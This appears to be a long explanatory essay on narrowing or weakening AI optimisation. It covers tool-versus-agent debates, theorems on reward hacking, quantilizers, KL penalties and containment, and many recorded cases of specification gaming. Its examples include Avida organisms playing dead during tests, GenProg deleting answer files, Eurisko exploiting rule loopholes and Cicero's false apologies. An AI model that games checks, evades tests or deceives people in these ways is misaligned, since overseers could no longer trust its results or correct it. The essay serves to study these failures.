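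Ngo replied that human evolution was a special case. People had to survive, compete and relearn most of their knowledge in each generation, whereas a network trained to answer questions might never develop long-term memory or self-awareness, because it wouldn't need them. Yudkowsky conceded that AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, had succeeded without human-level general intelligence, and that he could not have predicted this for 2021. He still thought that designing nanomachines would involve different kinds of thinking. Whether narrowed systems would be capable enough therefore depends on how many important problems can be solved, like protein folding, without human-level general intelligence.

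### Narrow parts in a general whole

Even if each part of a system is narrow, people can join the parts together. Ngo imagined a planner that only solves hypothetical problems and never carries out its plans. Yudkowsky agreed that this might be somewhat safer, but pointed out that someone could describe the real world to it as a hypothetical and add one line of code to carry out the answer.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their design. A user could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out each answer and report the results back. Drexler intends his services to be combined, and one of them develops new services. He argues that the combined system is not equivalent to one agent maximising a single goal, but says the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour need further study.

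The system might even recommend the change. *Tools want to become agents* argues that when you ask an AI for the best plan for using your resources, the AI is one of those resources. If it is the most capable of them, the best plan may be to let it act for you.

Bengio and colleagues would have a second copy of Scientist AI check the questions and answers and block any that seemed too dangerous. The checker would have to be at least as capable as the system it checks. They accept that technical measures won't be enough and that laws and treaties will also be needed, since somebody may build the agent on purpose. Because a person has to connect the parts, others at least have a chance to intervene. But testing the parts separately won't show what they can do together. The family might connect a planner, a robot arm and a shopping service that are each safe alone, and so give the planner a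 way to pay a neighbour to take the toys.

### Competition from general agents

The writer Gwern Branwen expects people to prefer agents anyway. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that people who use Google Maps really want to be at their destination without having to drive, not to get good directions.

Requiring human approval also slows the process down. If approval takes a fraction h of the time needed for each decision, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. When approval takes half the time, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. Gwern adds that the human contribution may become harmful as the AI improves. In a form of chess where people play with computer assistance, they used to win by choosing well among the programs' suggestions, but from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided the games.

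Gwern also thinks that agents will become more intelligent than systems that only answer questions, because agents can choose which data to study and which experiments to run. An agent can always refrain from acting, so in principle it can do anything a question-answering system can do. This argument works only if the agent learns when not to act. It also compares only ability, and a company might still prefer the weaker system if it had to pay for the damage an agent caused.

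Drexler agrees that speed can be a reason to leave small, urgent decisions to AI, but says that quality matters more in strategy. A system that could make an excellent strategic decision could also suggest excellent options, so leaders would lose little by choosing for themselves. That may be true for a government with a month to decide, but people at a trading firm can't choose among options in a microsecond.

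*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that AI companies are already trying to make their systems more agentic because customers want it. This is a reason not to rely on developers to choose narrow designs voluntarily, but those designs might still work if a law required them.

### Limits that end at the screen

Yudkowsky told Ngo that every AI output has effects in the world, even if the programmers describe the system as merely solving intellectual problems. Navigation apps, for example, only display routes, but as Gwern notes, so many drivers follow them that they change the traffic and sometimes make it worse. An AI restricted to words can do less directly, but it can still affect the world through people who act on what they read.

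Still, an output can affect people even if the system didn't choose it for that effect. An app that scores routes by their expected travel time may accidentally cause a traffic jam. If it instead scored routes by how many drivers followed them, it could score higher by exaggerating the delays on every other road. Drexler makes the same distinction when he argues that developers can optimise advice for the results it would have if people followed it, without optimising it to make them follow it.

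That distinction is hard to preserve in training if people reward the plans they like. The family might allow their robot only to write plans, and train it on how often they approve them. The robot would then search for words that get their approval, and an accurate description of the plan might not be the best way to get that approval.

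## What theorems show about restricted plans and limited optimisation

Researchers have proved exact versions of several arguments for narrowing or weakening a search. The family can use such a theorem to know what a restriction guarantees only if their robot fits the proof's assumptions.

### Proxies that leave something out

The family's camera counts only toys, though they care about other things too. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this situation mathematically. People's utility U(s) in a state s of the world rises with each of L features. The features compete for resources, so a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each feature. Every feature has a lowest possible value. A robot receives a proxy that rises with some of the features and doesn't depend on the rest, and it raises that proxy as far as it can.

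If the world settles into a final state, every feature the proxy leaves out ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could raise the proxy by lowering that feature slightly and using the freed resources on a feature the proxy includes, so it could not have finished.

The minimum may be harmless, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also worked out when the loss has no limit. Their condition is that, for any level of utility u, the possible states with utility at least u form a compact set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or has utility below u. Diminishing returns on every feature, together with a few technical assumptions, guarantee this condition. When it holds, for any u, optimising an incomplete proxy ends with utility at or below u, provided that an ignored feature can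 fall low enough.

The proof uses the same trade. Among the possible states with utility at least u, one has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can shift a little more from a feature the proxy ignores to one it measures, which raises the proxy score above that of any state with utility at least u. If the robot keeps raising the proxy, utility must therefore eventually fall below u and stay there.

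Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a social media feed that people value for its advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of its content and the well-being of its community. Utility is the sum of these four features, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose revenue and quality start at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a utility of 16, and the proxy counts only revenue and quality. If the system shifts resources evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and quality, utility rises to 20, when all four features equal 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. The early gains would have given the owners good reason to trust the proxy. The final loss is small only because no feature in this example can fall below zero.

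The theorem doesn't cover a robot that stops early, or a feature that improves whenever the proxy does. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two kinds of restriction help. One is to keep every ignored feature exactly where it started. A suitable proxy will then rise and fall with utility, because nothing else changes. This narrows the robot's options, but in practice the robot would have to hold constant a great many things that nobody had listed.

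The other remedy is to let the robot optimise only briefly before people revise the proxy. Each proxy should include the features with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resource, (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ). In the feed, a feature at level s has sensitivity 1/(2s). At the start, this is 1/2 for revenue and quality but only 1/14 for diversity and well-being, so the owners have chosen the right proxy. Once every feature reaches 5, the sensitivities are equal and the owners should stop the optimisation.

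This second guarantee assumes that people know their own sensitivities and that the robot wastes nothing. A wasteful robot might destroy most of the feed's diversity for a tiny gain in revenue. The best instruction to give the worst such robot is to switch off immediately.

A proxy can also fail by rewarding something in addition to the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that, in one constructed example, a small reward for a means to a goal can cause severe misalignment. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 100 for reaching the goal but can reach it only once every 1,000 steps. If the proxy also gives a reward of 5 for each step spent waiting at a stage along the way, the highest-scoring agent will wait there forever, because waiting yields 5 per step while reaching the goal yields an average of only 0.1.

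### Which proxies are safe to optimise

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem concerns where optimisation ends. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when raising a proxy can never make things worse, at any stage. They compare policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation and may include tossing coins. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward that policy π earns under the true reward, and J₂(π) what it earns under the proxy. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

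J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward can't be hacked if it gives all policies the same value or ranks them exactly as the true reward does. The question is whether any other proxy is unhackable.

In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because any set of rooms that scores higher than another on it contains at least as many rooms in total. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, even though cleaning two rooms is better.

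Suppose the robot can also toss a coin and clean the attic only if it lands heads. This policy has an average value of 0.5 on both the two-room proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy, but its true value is 1. Switching from the kitchen to the coin toss therefore raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, which makes the proxy hackable. The proxy and the house are the same as before, but the robot has more policies to choose from.

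Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies contains an open subset, every proxy is hackable on that set unless the proxy or the true reward is constant or the two rank the policies identically. A set contains an open subset if you can start from some policy in it, shift that policy's action probabilities slightly in any direction and still be inside the set. The theorem covers any environment with a finite number of situations and actions.

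The proof relies on geometry. A policy's value is

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a),

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s and F(s, a) counts how often the policy does so, with less weight on later occasions. Each reward therefore corresponds to an arrow in the space of possible counts, pointing in the direction in which value rises fastest. Let r₁ and r₂ be the arrows for the true reward and the proxy, both scaled to length 1. Unless they point the same way, a step in the direction r₂ − r₁ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. An open set has room for a small step of this kind, and the policies at its two ends show that the proxy is hackable.

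The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that are close to the best, or only policies that hardly ever randomise, because both sets contain open subsets.

The result for finite sets is more encouraging. For any true reward and any finite set of policies, some proxy is unhackable without being constant or ranking the policies exactly as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' counts must not all lie on one straight line. If they do, a reward can only rank the policies in one order, reverse that order or make them all equal.

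We can find such a proxy by gradually turning the arrow for the true reward towards one that would reverse the order of two policies. Any pair must tie before its order reverses, so stopping at the first tie gives a proxy that rates as equal two policies the true reward ranks differently, but never reverses the order of any pair.

Narrowing the set of policies can never make a safe proxy hackable, since any two policies that remain were there before. But it makes a hackable proxy safe only if it removes at least one policy from every pair that the proxy ranks wrongly. The finite-set theorem also guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists. To find it, the family might need the complete description of their values that they couldn't write. A finite set can also be very large. A robot with three possible actions in each of 20 situations has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, policies that involve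 no randomness.

A proxy can be hackable without ever leading to hacking. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes. A policy that solved climate change would make the dishwashing proxy hackable, because it would score badly on dishes while doing a great deal of good, but the robot is very unlikely to find such a policy, so nobody needs to worry about it. They accept that their definition is strict, but still conclude that developers have to prevent reward hacking by limiting the possible policies or controlling optimisation, unless they give up optimising rewards altogether.

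Later work has looked for weaker guarantees. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired proxy is unhackable relative to two policies, the one that scores best on the repaired proxy and a reference policy. If the proxy ranks the first policy above the reference, then that policy is at least as good as the reference under the true reward. The guarantee doesn't cover other policies the system might pass through on the way to the best-scoring one.

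### Errors in the model of the world

A planner with a perfect scoring function can still go wrong if it predicts the results of its plans badly. Such errors matter for Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal, in which a verifier proves that an AI is safe according to a world model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a model exploitable if some policy looks better than another in the model but is worse in reality.

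The theorem for large sets also holds for world models. On any set of policies that contains an open subset, a world model is exploitable unless it or reality gives every policy the same value, or the two rank the policies identically. The reassuring result for finite sets does not carry over, because value no longer depends linearly on the model's probabilities. The paper gives a counterexample in which the conditions that guarantee an unhackable proxy don't guarantee an unexploitable model.

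Limiting how far ahead the planner looks does give a guarantee. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and for every situation and action, the model's probability for any event at the next step is within δ of the real one. If we tolerate errors up to ε, the planner can safely look

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

steps ahead. Within that horizon, the model and reality never rank two policies in opposite orders with a gap larger than ε in both. (Steps ahead here means 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the one before.)

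For example, let ε be 1, the most that a single step can earn. The safe horizon is 11 steps with an error of 1%, and 101 steps with an error of 0.01%. Making the model a hundred times as accurate therefore lets the robot look only about nine times as far ahead. Nobody can improve the formula without further assumptions, because some models reach the limit exactly. But δ has to cover the model's worst error anywhere, and the family may have no way to measure that error for a living room.

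### Choosing at random from the better plans

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer ranks the plans from a trusted source and picks one at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her design, gives the example of a program built to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it crashes the market. Such a program would take whichever plan made the most money, but a quantilizer would choose from the plans of, say, ordinary traders.

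Let D(x) be the probability that the source produces plan x, and Q(x) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The plans in the top fraction have a total probability of q under D. To make their probabilities add up to 1, the quantilizer divides each by q. It never picks any other plan, so for every plan

Q(x) ≤ D(x)/q.

Now let c(x) be the harm a plan does, which can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding up over all plans gives

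Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(x)c(x).

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the source's. The designers don't have to know which plans are harmful, or even what the harm would be.

A quantilizer achieves the highest expected score possible when no plan may become more than 1/q times as likely as it is under D. It gives the top-scoring plan as much probability as this limit allows, then the next, and so on until no probability is left. Picking the best of n random plans from D satisfies a similar limit. Plan x can win only if it is drawn at least once, and the chance of that is at most n × D(x), so picking the best of 1,000 carries the same worst-case risk as a quantilizer with q = 0.001.

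Suppose one plan in a million from the source is disastrous, and the family sets q = 0.001. The chance of disaster is then at most 0.000001/0.001, or one in a thousand. It reaches that figure only if every disastrous plan is among the top thousandth. The earlier example did reach its limit. People hid toys under the sofa in 2% of the recordings, and the robot that copied the top tenth hid them there 20% of the time.

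A one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster may be acceptable for a single decision, but the risk grows with repeated use. If the draws are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in n uses can be as high as 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Number of uses | Risk from copying the source | Highest possible risk from the quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
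| 10,000 | 1% | Over 99.99% |

The family would have to raise q to 0.1 to be sure of keeping the risk over 1,000 uses to about 1%, and the plans would then be less useful.

Repeated use creates another problem when harm takes more than one step. Suppose the robot buys a firework on Monday and lights it indoors on Tuesday. Each draw can make a plan up to 1,000 times as likely, so two draws can make that pair of plans up to a million times as likely. If the source produces the pair once in a million times, the quantilizer could produce it every time and stay within the limit. The family could avoid this by having the robot rank plans for the whole week and draw one of those, but then it would select far less strongly for a tidy floor on any one day.

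The guarantee also depends on how rarely the source produces disastrous plans. To be 95% confident that fewer than one plan in a million is disastrous, the family would have to examine about three million plans, be able to recognise a disastrous one, and find none.

### Penalties for straying from trusted behaviour

AI developers more often weaken optimisation with a penalty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training raises the predicted score. To stop the trained model from exploiting errors in those predictions, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence,

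Σ π(x) × ln(π(x)/π₀(x)),

where π₀(x) is the original model's probability of giving answer x and π(x) is the trained model's.

According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), whether this works depends on how common enormous errors are. If the errors are light-tailed, meaning that the chance of a large error shrinks at least exponentially with its size, loosening the penalty lets the best policy achieve as much real utility as you like. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn as much reward as you like but are no more useful than the original model.

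Suppose, for example, that the chance of an answer's score being too high by more than t is 1/t². The original model then gives an answer that is overrated by more than a million points once in 10¹² times. If training makes it give such an answer once in a thousand times and otherwise leaves its behaviour unchanged, its average score rises by about a thousand points or more, but the KL divergence is at most 0.001 × ln(10¹²), or about 0.028. With larger and rarer errors, training can make the average score arbitrarily high and the divergence arbitrarily small without improving the model's ordinary answers.

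If the errors instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a model with the same divergence could raise its average error by at most √(2 × 0.028), or about 0.24 points. Any further increase in its score would have to come from better answers.

This penalty limits KL divergence, which is an average, whereas a quantilizer limits how much more likely any single answer can become. Under the penalty, a model can make a very rare answer enormously more likely with little increase in KL divergence. In the example, training makes the overrated answers a billion times as likely. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 could make them at most a thousand times as likely, which would bring their probability to one in a billion. Yet the quantilizer's KL divergence from the source is ln(1,000), or about 6.9, roughly 250 times that of the model that exploits the errors. A small KL divergence is therefore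 not a reliable sign that a model is safe from rare, extreme behaviour.

The light-tailed result also requires an assumption about which answers the reward model scores wrongly. If it gave high scores mainly to bad answers, training would produce bad answers even if no single error were very large. The heavy-tailed result is less alarming than the paper's title suggests, since the policies it describes do about as well as the original model on average. They become dangerous only if the overrated answers are harmful.

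Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found errors that looked light-tailed, which may help explain why the penalty has often worked. But they warn that future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed errors, since heavy-tailed distributions are common in the real world. For instance, if a bug lets a program write its own test score, the error has no natural limit.

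### What no checker can decide

Some people hope to contain a powerful AI by checking in advance whether it will do harm. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021) that no checker can do this for every program. They assume that a superintelligence includes every program that can run on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and that the inputs to these programs may be as complex as the state of the world.

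The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a perfect harm checker existed. For any harmless program T and input I, we could write a new program that runs T on I and then, if T stops, does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when T stops, so the checker could solve Turing's problem. Since that is impossible, no perfect harm checker exists.

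This proof rules out a checker that gives the right answer about every program, but not one that sometimes answers "don't know". Such a checker can work as a whitelist, approving only programs it can prove safe. It will reject some harmless programs, but it need never approve a harmful one. The proof also doesn't imply that an AI could escape from a locked computer, because we may be able to stop a program even when we can't predict what it will do.

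The theorem also doesn't apply to sufficiently restricted programs. If the robot's controller has 20 bits of memory and a fixed list of possible inputs and outputs, it has only 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 internal states. A checker can follow every path through those states and find out whether any leads to a forbidden output. Programmers can get a similar result by requiring every program to stop within a fixed number of steps.

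Every real computer has finite memory, so in principle the restricted case covers all of them. In practice, even a controller with 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe and too many to check one by one. Checkers can still handle some large programs by proving facts about many states at once, as long as programmers write the code with such proofs in mind. Dickson's objection still applies to these programs, because the proof covers their outputs and not the effects of those outputs in the living room.

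### Strategies that work in many environments

The results so far describe what a search will do with a fixed score and a fixed set of plans. Training also affects which habits a system brings to its tasks. Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed Apollo's framework for measuring this effect, Trait Selection Decomposition. Under this framework, more varied training with the same amount of computing should favour strategies that work across environments, such as working out what the grader rewards and doing that.

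A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a system can learn either a separate skill for each environment or one general strategy that works in all of them. Each local skill starts with a weight of 1 in 100, and the general strategy starts with a weight of 1 in a million. Training lasts 20 rounds, and each round doubles the weight of whatever earns reward in that round's environment.

If all 20 rounds take place in one environment, both weights double 20 times, and the local skill stays 10,000 times as strong as the general strategy. If the rounds are spread evenly over four environments, each local skill doubles only five times, while the general strategy doubles 20 times. The general strategy's strength relative to each local skill grows by a factor of 2¹⁵ = 32,768, so it ends up about three times as strong as each of them. With two environments, its relative strength grows by a factor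 of only 1,024, and it remains weaker.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, reports the same pattern in a more detailed toy model. Enough variety in training could make reward-seeking dominant, however unlikely it was at the start. The boundary between cases where it became dominant and cases where it didn't was roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes.

The calculation assumes that the general strategy earns as much reward as the local skills and that training strengthens both equally fast. It also applies to any habit that transfers well, such as doing arithmetic correctly or checking one's work, and developers vary training because they want such abilities. So the result is a reason to watch which habits spread during varied training, and it gives some support to Drexler's proposal for separate, narrow services, but it doesn't prove that varied training produces reward-seekers.

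Evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that an OpenAI model sided more with its grader as reinforcement learning went on. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after such training, and did not find the effect. Neither experiment directly tests the prediction, because neither compares narrow training with varied training at the same cost.

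### Guarantees from narrowing and from weakening

As with the three robots, a good boundary can rule out a bad plan completely, while weakening the search only makes the plan less likely. But somebody has to describe what to hold constant or what to forbid.

A quantilizer's guarantee covers plans that nobody has thought of, because the proof doesn't rely on listing them. That makes it a better answer to cognitive uncontainability, at least where people have a source of plans they can trust. A KL penalty also keeps a planner close to trusted behaviour, but it doesn't give this protection.

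When designers combine the two kinds of guarantee, their effects multiply. Suppose the family filters the source before the quantilizer ranks the plans, and the filter removes 99% of the disastrous ones, weighted by how often they occur. The source's risk falls from one in a million to about one in a hundred million. With q = 0.001, the risk per use is then at most about one in 100,000, and over 1,000 uses it is at most about 1% instead of 63%. These bounds hold even if every disastrous plan the filter misses has an excellent score.

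## Evidence from simulated evolution and early search programs

Researchers had seen search programs find unforeseen plans, and find more after a patch, decades before anyone proved theorems about this behavior. Most of the early cases come from digital evolution, in which a program without any foresight copies candidate designs with small random changes, scores each one with a fitness function, and copies the best scorers again.

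### A circuit that picked up radio signals

Paul Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady alternating signal, from ten transistors. Engineers normally control the timing with a capacitor, but large capacitors are difficult to fit on a chip, so he left them out. Instead of simulating the candidates, his computer set up each one on a real board of programmable switches, measured its output for two milliseconds and gave it a score. In 2002, Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio*, gave the score for signals above 60 hertz as

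a + k × (l/h) × (T − |T − f|),

where a is the average strength of the output, f its average frequency, l and h the lowest and highest frequencies measured, T the target of 25,000 hertz, and k a constant. The second part rewards a steady signal near the target. Layzell had first tried to reward only oscillation, but random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so evolution had nothing to build on. He therefore rewarded any strong output, even noise.

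Ten of his 20 runs produced a working oscillator within 1% of the target. Some other circuits produced weak, fluctuating signals. They were apparently amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory, and these waves were steady enough over two milliseconds to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial.

Layzell meant to search among ways of wiring transistors together. But the score depended only on the output, and anything in the room that affected the board electrically could change the output. Some of his earlier circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was plugged in, because they used it as a path to ground. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. A search can therefore leave its intended domain without representing anything outside it, as long as something outside can affect the score.

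Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not practically have produced the radio, because its programmers would have had to specify in advance how radio waves affect the circuit. This is a reason to keep a search inside a simulation, but simulations run on software that has its own flaws. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1997 student competition in five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many games by choosing a square very far away. Its opponents' programs enlarged their stored boards to include it, ran out of memory and crashed.

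### Organisms that were slow only in the test

Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, works with Avida, software in which short programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Programs that perform certain calculations run faster and so make more copies. Ofria wanted to study how the programs evolve to withstand a high mutation rate. Faster copying would have confused the results, so he tried to stop copying rates from rising.

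Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while, then started to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and organisms had evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received them. They seemed to be playing dead during the test, but copied faster than their ancestors outside it. Discover (2005) gave an early account of this arrangement, and Lehman and colleagues later told the full story.

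Ofria's first patch gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the ordinary environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because organisms now performed the useful calculations only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow in the test, and if it survived, it could copy itself faster afterwards.

More tests would have made this harder without ruling it out. An organism that did the calculations half the time would pass ten tests in a row only about once in a thousand attempts, but one that did them a tenth of the time would still pass all ten in 35% of attempts. Ofria's next patch succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting, during the run, any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

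In both evasions, the organisms copied themselves slowly in the test and fast outside it, so the second was a close variant of the first. Arbital predicts that close variants will keep appearing when designers can't fully specify what they want. Ofria could specify exactly what he wanted, which was for copying rates not to rise, but his earlier attempts failed because they measured those rates only in the test.

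Peter Krcah had a similar problem when he evolved simulated creatures to jump. He first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them on how high the block that started nearest the ground rose. This still rewarded height, and it produced creatures with a few large blocks on top of a long pole, which fell head first and swung their feet into the air. Judging by their scores, jumping had improved nearly tenfold, and Krcah discovered the trick only when he watched them move.

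### Eurisko and the changing rules

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built Eurisko to discover heuristics, or rules of thumb that guide a search. In 1981 he used it to enter a tournament of Trillion Credit Squadron, a wargame in which players spend an imaginary budget on a fleet of spaceships. In *EURISKO*, his 1983 account of the program, Lenat estimated that each ship had 50 features with about ten possible values each, which makes about 10⁵⁰ possible designs per ship.

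The game's designers had concluded from a computer model that the best fleet would have about 20 huge ships, and most players brought something similar. Eurisko started from a fleet of this kind, varied it, simulated battles and turned the results into new design rules. According to Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), it arrived at the winning fleet after some 10,000 battles. The fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In the first four exchanges of fire in a typical battle, it lost 50 ships but sank 19 of the enemy's 20.

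The fleet also included a tiny ship that ordinary enemies could not hit. Eurisko had found this design when a lifeboat survived round after round of a simulated battle. If the main fleet was losing, Lenat could leave the tiny ship in front while the others withdrew for repairs, then start the battle again.

The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko's new fleet won again.

| Tactic found for 1981 | Rule change for 1982 | New design in 1982 |
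|---|---|---|
| Fighters that carried themselves into battle, then dropped the extra equipment | Ban on such fighters | No direct replacement reported |
| Damaged warships that immediately swapped places with warships serving as fuel tenders | Slower swaps | Damaged ships that sank themselves so as not to make the fleet less agile |
| A tiny ship that nobody could hit, protecting the others during repairs | Ban on repairs and on the tiny ship | A ship with powerful weapons and almost no defence |
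| Mostly slow, heavily armoured ships | Changes that removed most of the fleet's unusual features | Mostly very fast, unarmoured ships |

In *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (1983), Lenat wrote that the rule changes created more loopholes than they closed. He attributed the new designs to the revised rules as a whole, so the table's last two columns correspond only loosely.

Most of this evidence comes from Lenat, who had an interest in showing his program at its best. *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982), a draft set of rule changes from early 1982, provides some support from another source. Housman proposed abolishing repairs and ensuring that every ship could be hit. He also complained that designers were buying single weapons only to exploit a rule about damage, and Lenat had put one laser on most of his ships to absorb damage. But Housman was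 writing about players in general. He added that many were trying to use robot pilots to get round a limit on the number of pilots, so people were finding loopholes without Eurisko's help.

Lenat did much of the work himself. He looked through the results after each night's run, rewarded heuristics he liked and removed bad ones, and he gave himself 60% of the credit for the win. Eurisko could also exploit his scoring system. One heuristic that did nothing useful kept gaining value by finding the most highly rated new ideas and entering its own name as their creator.

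The 1982 fleet was also in some ways the opposite of the 1981 fleet, so the case is better evidence that a search can get past repeated patches than that it will settle on the nearest alternative. But Eurisko kept some general heuristics, such as choosing designs that were nearly but not quite extreme. These heuristics helped when the organisers published the final rules only about a week before the tournament. The organisers later told Lenat that they would stop holding tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, and he withdrew.

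### From evolved creatures to foundation models

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, August 2026) describes 26 more recent cases, 16 of them newly documented, from the work of over 100 researchers. It concentrates on surprises that came up while researchers were studying something else, and mostly leaves out tests designed to see whether a model would blackmail or manipulate somebody.

In a version of the computer game StarCraft II, researchers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units, some of which had regenerating shields. Instead of destroying these units, the agents learned to let the shields recover and then damage them again. After the researchers patched this, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

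In other cases, one patch was enough. A programmer trained an agent to explore the game Pokémon Red by rewarding it for reaching screens it had not seen before. The agent stayed in the starting town, where moving water, flowers and passers-by kept producing slightly different screens. He raised the threshold for counting a screen as new, and the agent explored the rest of the map. Another team had people judge whether a robot was grasping an object, and the robot learned to put its hand between the object and the camera. The team solved this by adding visual cues that helped the judges see depth.

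Dharna and colleagues argue that foundation models, large models trained on vast amounts of internet data, still have these problems and can make them worse. One likely reason is that a foundation model's training data already contains many tricks that people use, while digital evolution has to find every trick by chance.

Cicero, a Meta program that combined a language model with a planner, may be an early example. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances before moving their armies. Its developers trained it to send messages that matched its plans, so it generally would not lie about what it was going to do. When an honest message would have hurt its position, a filter blocked the message and Cicero sent nothing. After a move that its ally disliked, it often apologised and claimed that it would have changed its orders if it had seen the ally's message in time,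 and the ally often forgave it.

The developers' restriction covered only plans, so it did not apply to Cicero's false apology, which was about the past. Cicero may not have searched for a way round the restriction. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop it, thought it had probably learned the excuse from its training data, where people often said such things after a silence. If so, imitating people may be enough to produce behaviour that a restriction misses, even when nothing is searching for a gap.

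A collection of cases can illustrate the claim that foundation models make old problems worse, but measuring the effect would require comparing older and newer systems on the same tasks.

### Why the collections give no rate

Lehman and colleagues asked digital-evolution mailing lists for stories of surprising results, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes as a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the experiments in which nothing surprising happened, so the collection can't show how common surprises are. They would be common if the 32 anecdotes came from 100 experiments, but if they came from 100,000, only about one experiment in 3,000 would have produced a published anecdote.

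Published papers probably underreport surprises, because researchers tend to treat them as a nuisance, fix the bug, rerun the experiment and report only the new result. Lehman and colleagues therefore collected many stories that researchers had shared only by word of mouth. They think the most common surprise is a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they selected for.

With repeated patching, the bias is probably reversed, because a patch that fails twice makes a better story than one that works the first time. Even so, the collection includes several patches that worked. In one experiment, researchers wanted neural networks to learn which objects were safe to eat. Food and poison always appeared in turn, so the networks just alternated between eating and not eating. The researchers solved the problem by randomizing the order.

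Another program, GenProg, evolved repairs for faulty software. Given a faulty sorting program, it made the program return an empty list, which counted as correctly sorted. In another experiment, one of its candidate programs deleted the files containing the right answers, and the test then gave every candidate a perfect score. GenProg's users eventually got real repairs by changing the score or forbidding certain actions.

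Some cases ended too early to show whether patching would have worked. William Punch used evolution to help physicists look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. In the first results, all the atoms were at the same point. The physicists changed their model to forbid this, but ended the collaboration when the next results violated another physical law.

Planned experiments can provide the missing count of total attempts. According to Discover, Ofria and his colleagues ran 50 Avida populations with rewards for an operation that compares two binary numbers digit by digit. Organisms that could do it evolved in 23 of the populations, using a completely different method in each. These figures show how often evolution found varied ways to do what the researchers wanted. To measure how often systems evade patches, researchers have to patch the same kind of system repeatedly and count the patches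 that hold as well as those that fail.

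## Experiments that patch exploits one after another

In 2026, several research groups let a system search for exploits, patched what it found, and let it search again.

A system can get past a patch with a near-equivalent of the forbidden plan, which earns its score in the same way but differs in a detail the patch doesn't cover. If the family bans hiding toys under the sofa and the robot hides them under the rug, it is still relying on the fact that the camera can't see under things. The system can also use an unrelated exploit, which relies on a different weakness, such as a camera plug within the robot's reach. Arbital's claim is about near-equivalents. The family could block those by banning the robot from hiding toys under anything, but the robot could still unplug the camera.

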